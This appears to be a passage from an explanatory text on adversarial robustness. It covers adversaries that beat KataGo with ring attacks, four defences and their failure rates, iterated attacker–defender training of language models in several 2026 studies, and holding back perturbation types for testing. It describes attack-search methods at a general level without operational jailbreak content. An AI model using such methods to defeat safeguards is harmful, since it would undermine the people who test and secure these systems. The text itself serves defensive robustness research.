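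The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired version. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Like the Air Force's targeting program, KataGo gave no useful warning that it was failing.

More search helped KataGo only a little. The adversary won 97% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above human strength. At ten million positions, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

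The adversary otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent.

### Four attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo searching 32 positions per move. That result alone would have suggested that the repair had worked, but after more training against the improved versions, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

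*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. The table gives the results for adversaries trained against each defence.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
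| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rates aren't a reliable way to rank the defences. The December 2023 version also had an entirely new weakness. An adversary tricked it into giving away two stones for no benefit and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. Wu added positions from these attacks to KataGo's training, and the researchers then beat the May 2024 version with a larger ring.

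In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. To check the result, the researchers trained a separate adversary outside the nine rounds, with less than 5% of the computing used to train the final KataGo. This adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096.

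KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. For the last defence, the researchers tested this idea by training a new program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at the level of top professionals but was still vulnerable to rings, so the network type was not the cause. The researchers think self-play training is a likely remaining explanation, because a program that only plays copies of itself may encounter few rings.

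More recent news doesn't settle whether KataGo can now withstand the attack. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. He had a two-stone head start and played a calm, territorial style in the deciding game, so the match mainly shows that KataGo is still stronger in normal play. The Chinese report 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) says that in an August livestream, the former world champion Ke Jie claimed people could now beat the best Go programs by playing like an idiot. He mentioned wins in which the program had a nine-stone head start, which matches the earlier results, so he may have been describing those rather than a new test.

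### Does each round make attacks harder?

A length check in tsort covers every long word because it expresses the general rule. Training on ring positions taught KataGo to handle those rings and some similar ones, but not the general idea of a ring in danger. Tseng and colleagues note that the variants look only slightly different to people, who can learn to defend against all of them. Repairing one failure at a time works poorly when each repair covers only a small part of the weakness.

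An imperfect repair can still be worthwhile if it increases the resources needed for the next attack. Wang and colleagues found that their adversary needed more computing for each gain in win rate against the trained KataGo than against the original. They thought much more training of this kind might make attacks require too much computing to find. The separate adversary's 4% win rate at 4,096 positions supports this, since the original adversary won almost every game at that level.

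The computing required doesn't clearly favour the defender, though. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. A developer who waits for others to publish attacks can therefore train against them with relatively little computing, but one who wants to find them first has to run the search too. Once someone has found an attack, others can copy it with almost no further computing, as the Go expert did.

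Experiments with language models show that repeated rounds help, but usually by less each time. *CHASE* (2026) trained an attacking and a defending model against each other in three rounds and measured harmful answers under five attacks not used in training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harm score fell from about 0.48 before training to 0.27, 0.16 and 0.12 after successive rounds. In *EvoDefense* (2026), a second round reduced one attack's success rate on a small model from 8.1% to 2.8%, but further gains were often small after two to five rounds.

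A plateau may mean that few weaknesses remain, or only that the attacker is failing to find them. Three of the KataGo versions from the nine rounds seemed hard to beat because their own adversaries did badly against them, but the final adversary beat all three. *GPT-Red* (2026) similarly found that attacking models often settled on a narrow set of strategies, and that training them against several defenders made their attacks more varied. Before treating a plateau as success, a developer should start a new attacker from scratch or bring in a different team.

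### Holding back some perturbations

Any repair can make a system pass its tests without making it more robust in general. The programmer who doubled tsort's space to 100 characters made it pass the saved test but left the fault in place. Developers of neural networks can do the same without noticing, because training automatically fits the network to whatever distinguishes the test inputs.

Testing a repaired system on new examples of the same perturbation won't show whether it fails on other kinds. The noise-trained network that Yin and colleagues tested would have kept passing tests with random noise, but it did worse in fog than an ordinary network. Developers can catch such failures by holding back whole kinds of perturbation. A developer with ten kinds of image corruption might use seven for training and repairs, and keep fog, glare and motion blur for a final test.

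The held-back kinds should cause failures in different ways. If a developer trains on one type of blur and holds back another, a good result is little evidence that the system can handle fog. The test also has to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. *RvB* (2026) tested a language model's defences on four outside sets of hostile prompts, and the defences' success rate on one set rose from 96% to 99%. But after the final round, they stopped only 45% of the attacks from the study's own red team. The outside prompts were evidently much easier, so the 99% is weak evidence of robustness.

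A developer who holds back perturbations gives up the chance to train on them. If the network fails in fog and the developer then adds fog to the training data, the developer can no longer use fog to test how the network copes with an unfamiliar kind of perturbation. That test now needs another kind, just as a tester needs a fresh sample after repairing a program. Alternatively, the developer can leave out each of the ten kinds in turn, train a network on the other nine and test it on the missing one. This gives ten estimates of how well the training method copes with an unfamiliar perturbation, but it takes ten training runs. The developer can then train the final network on all ten kinds.
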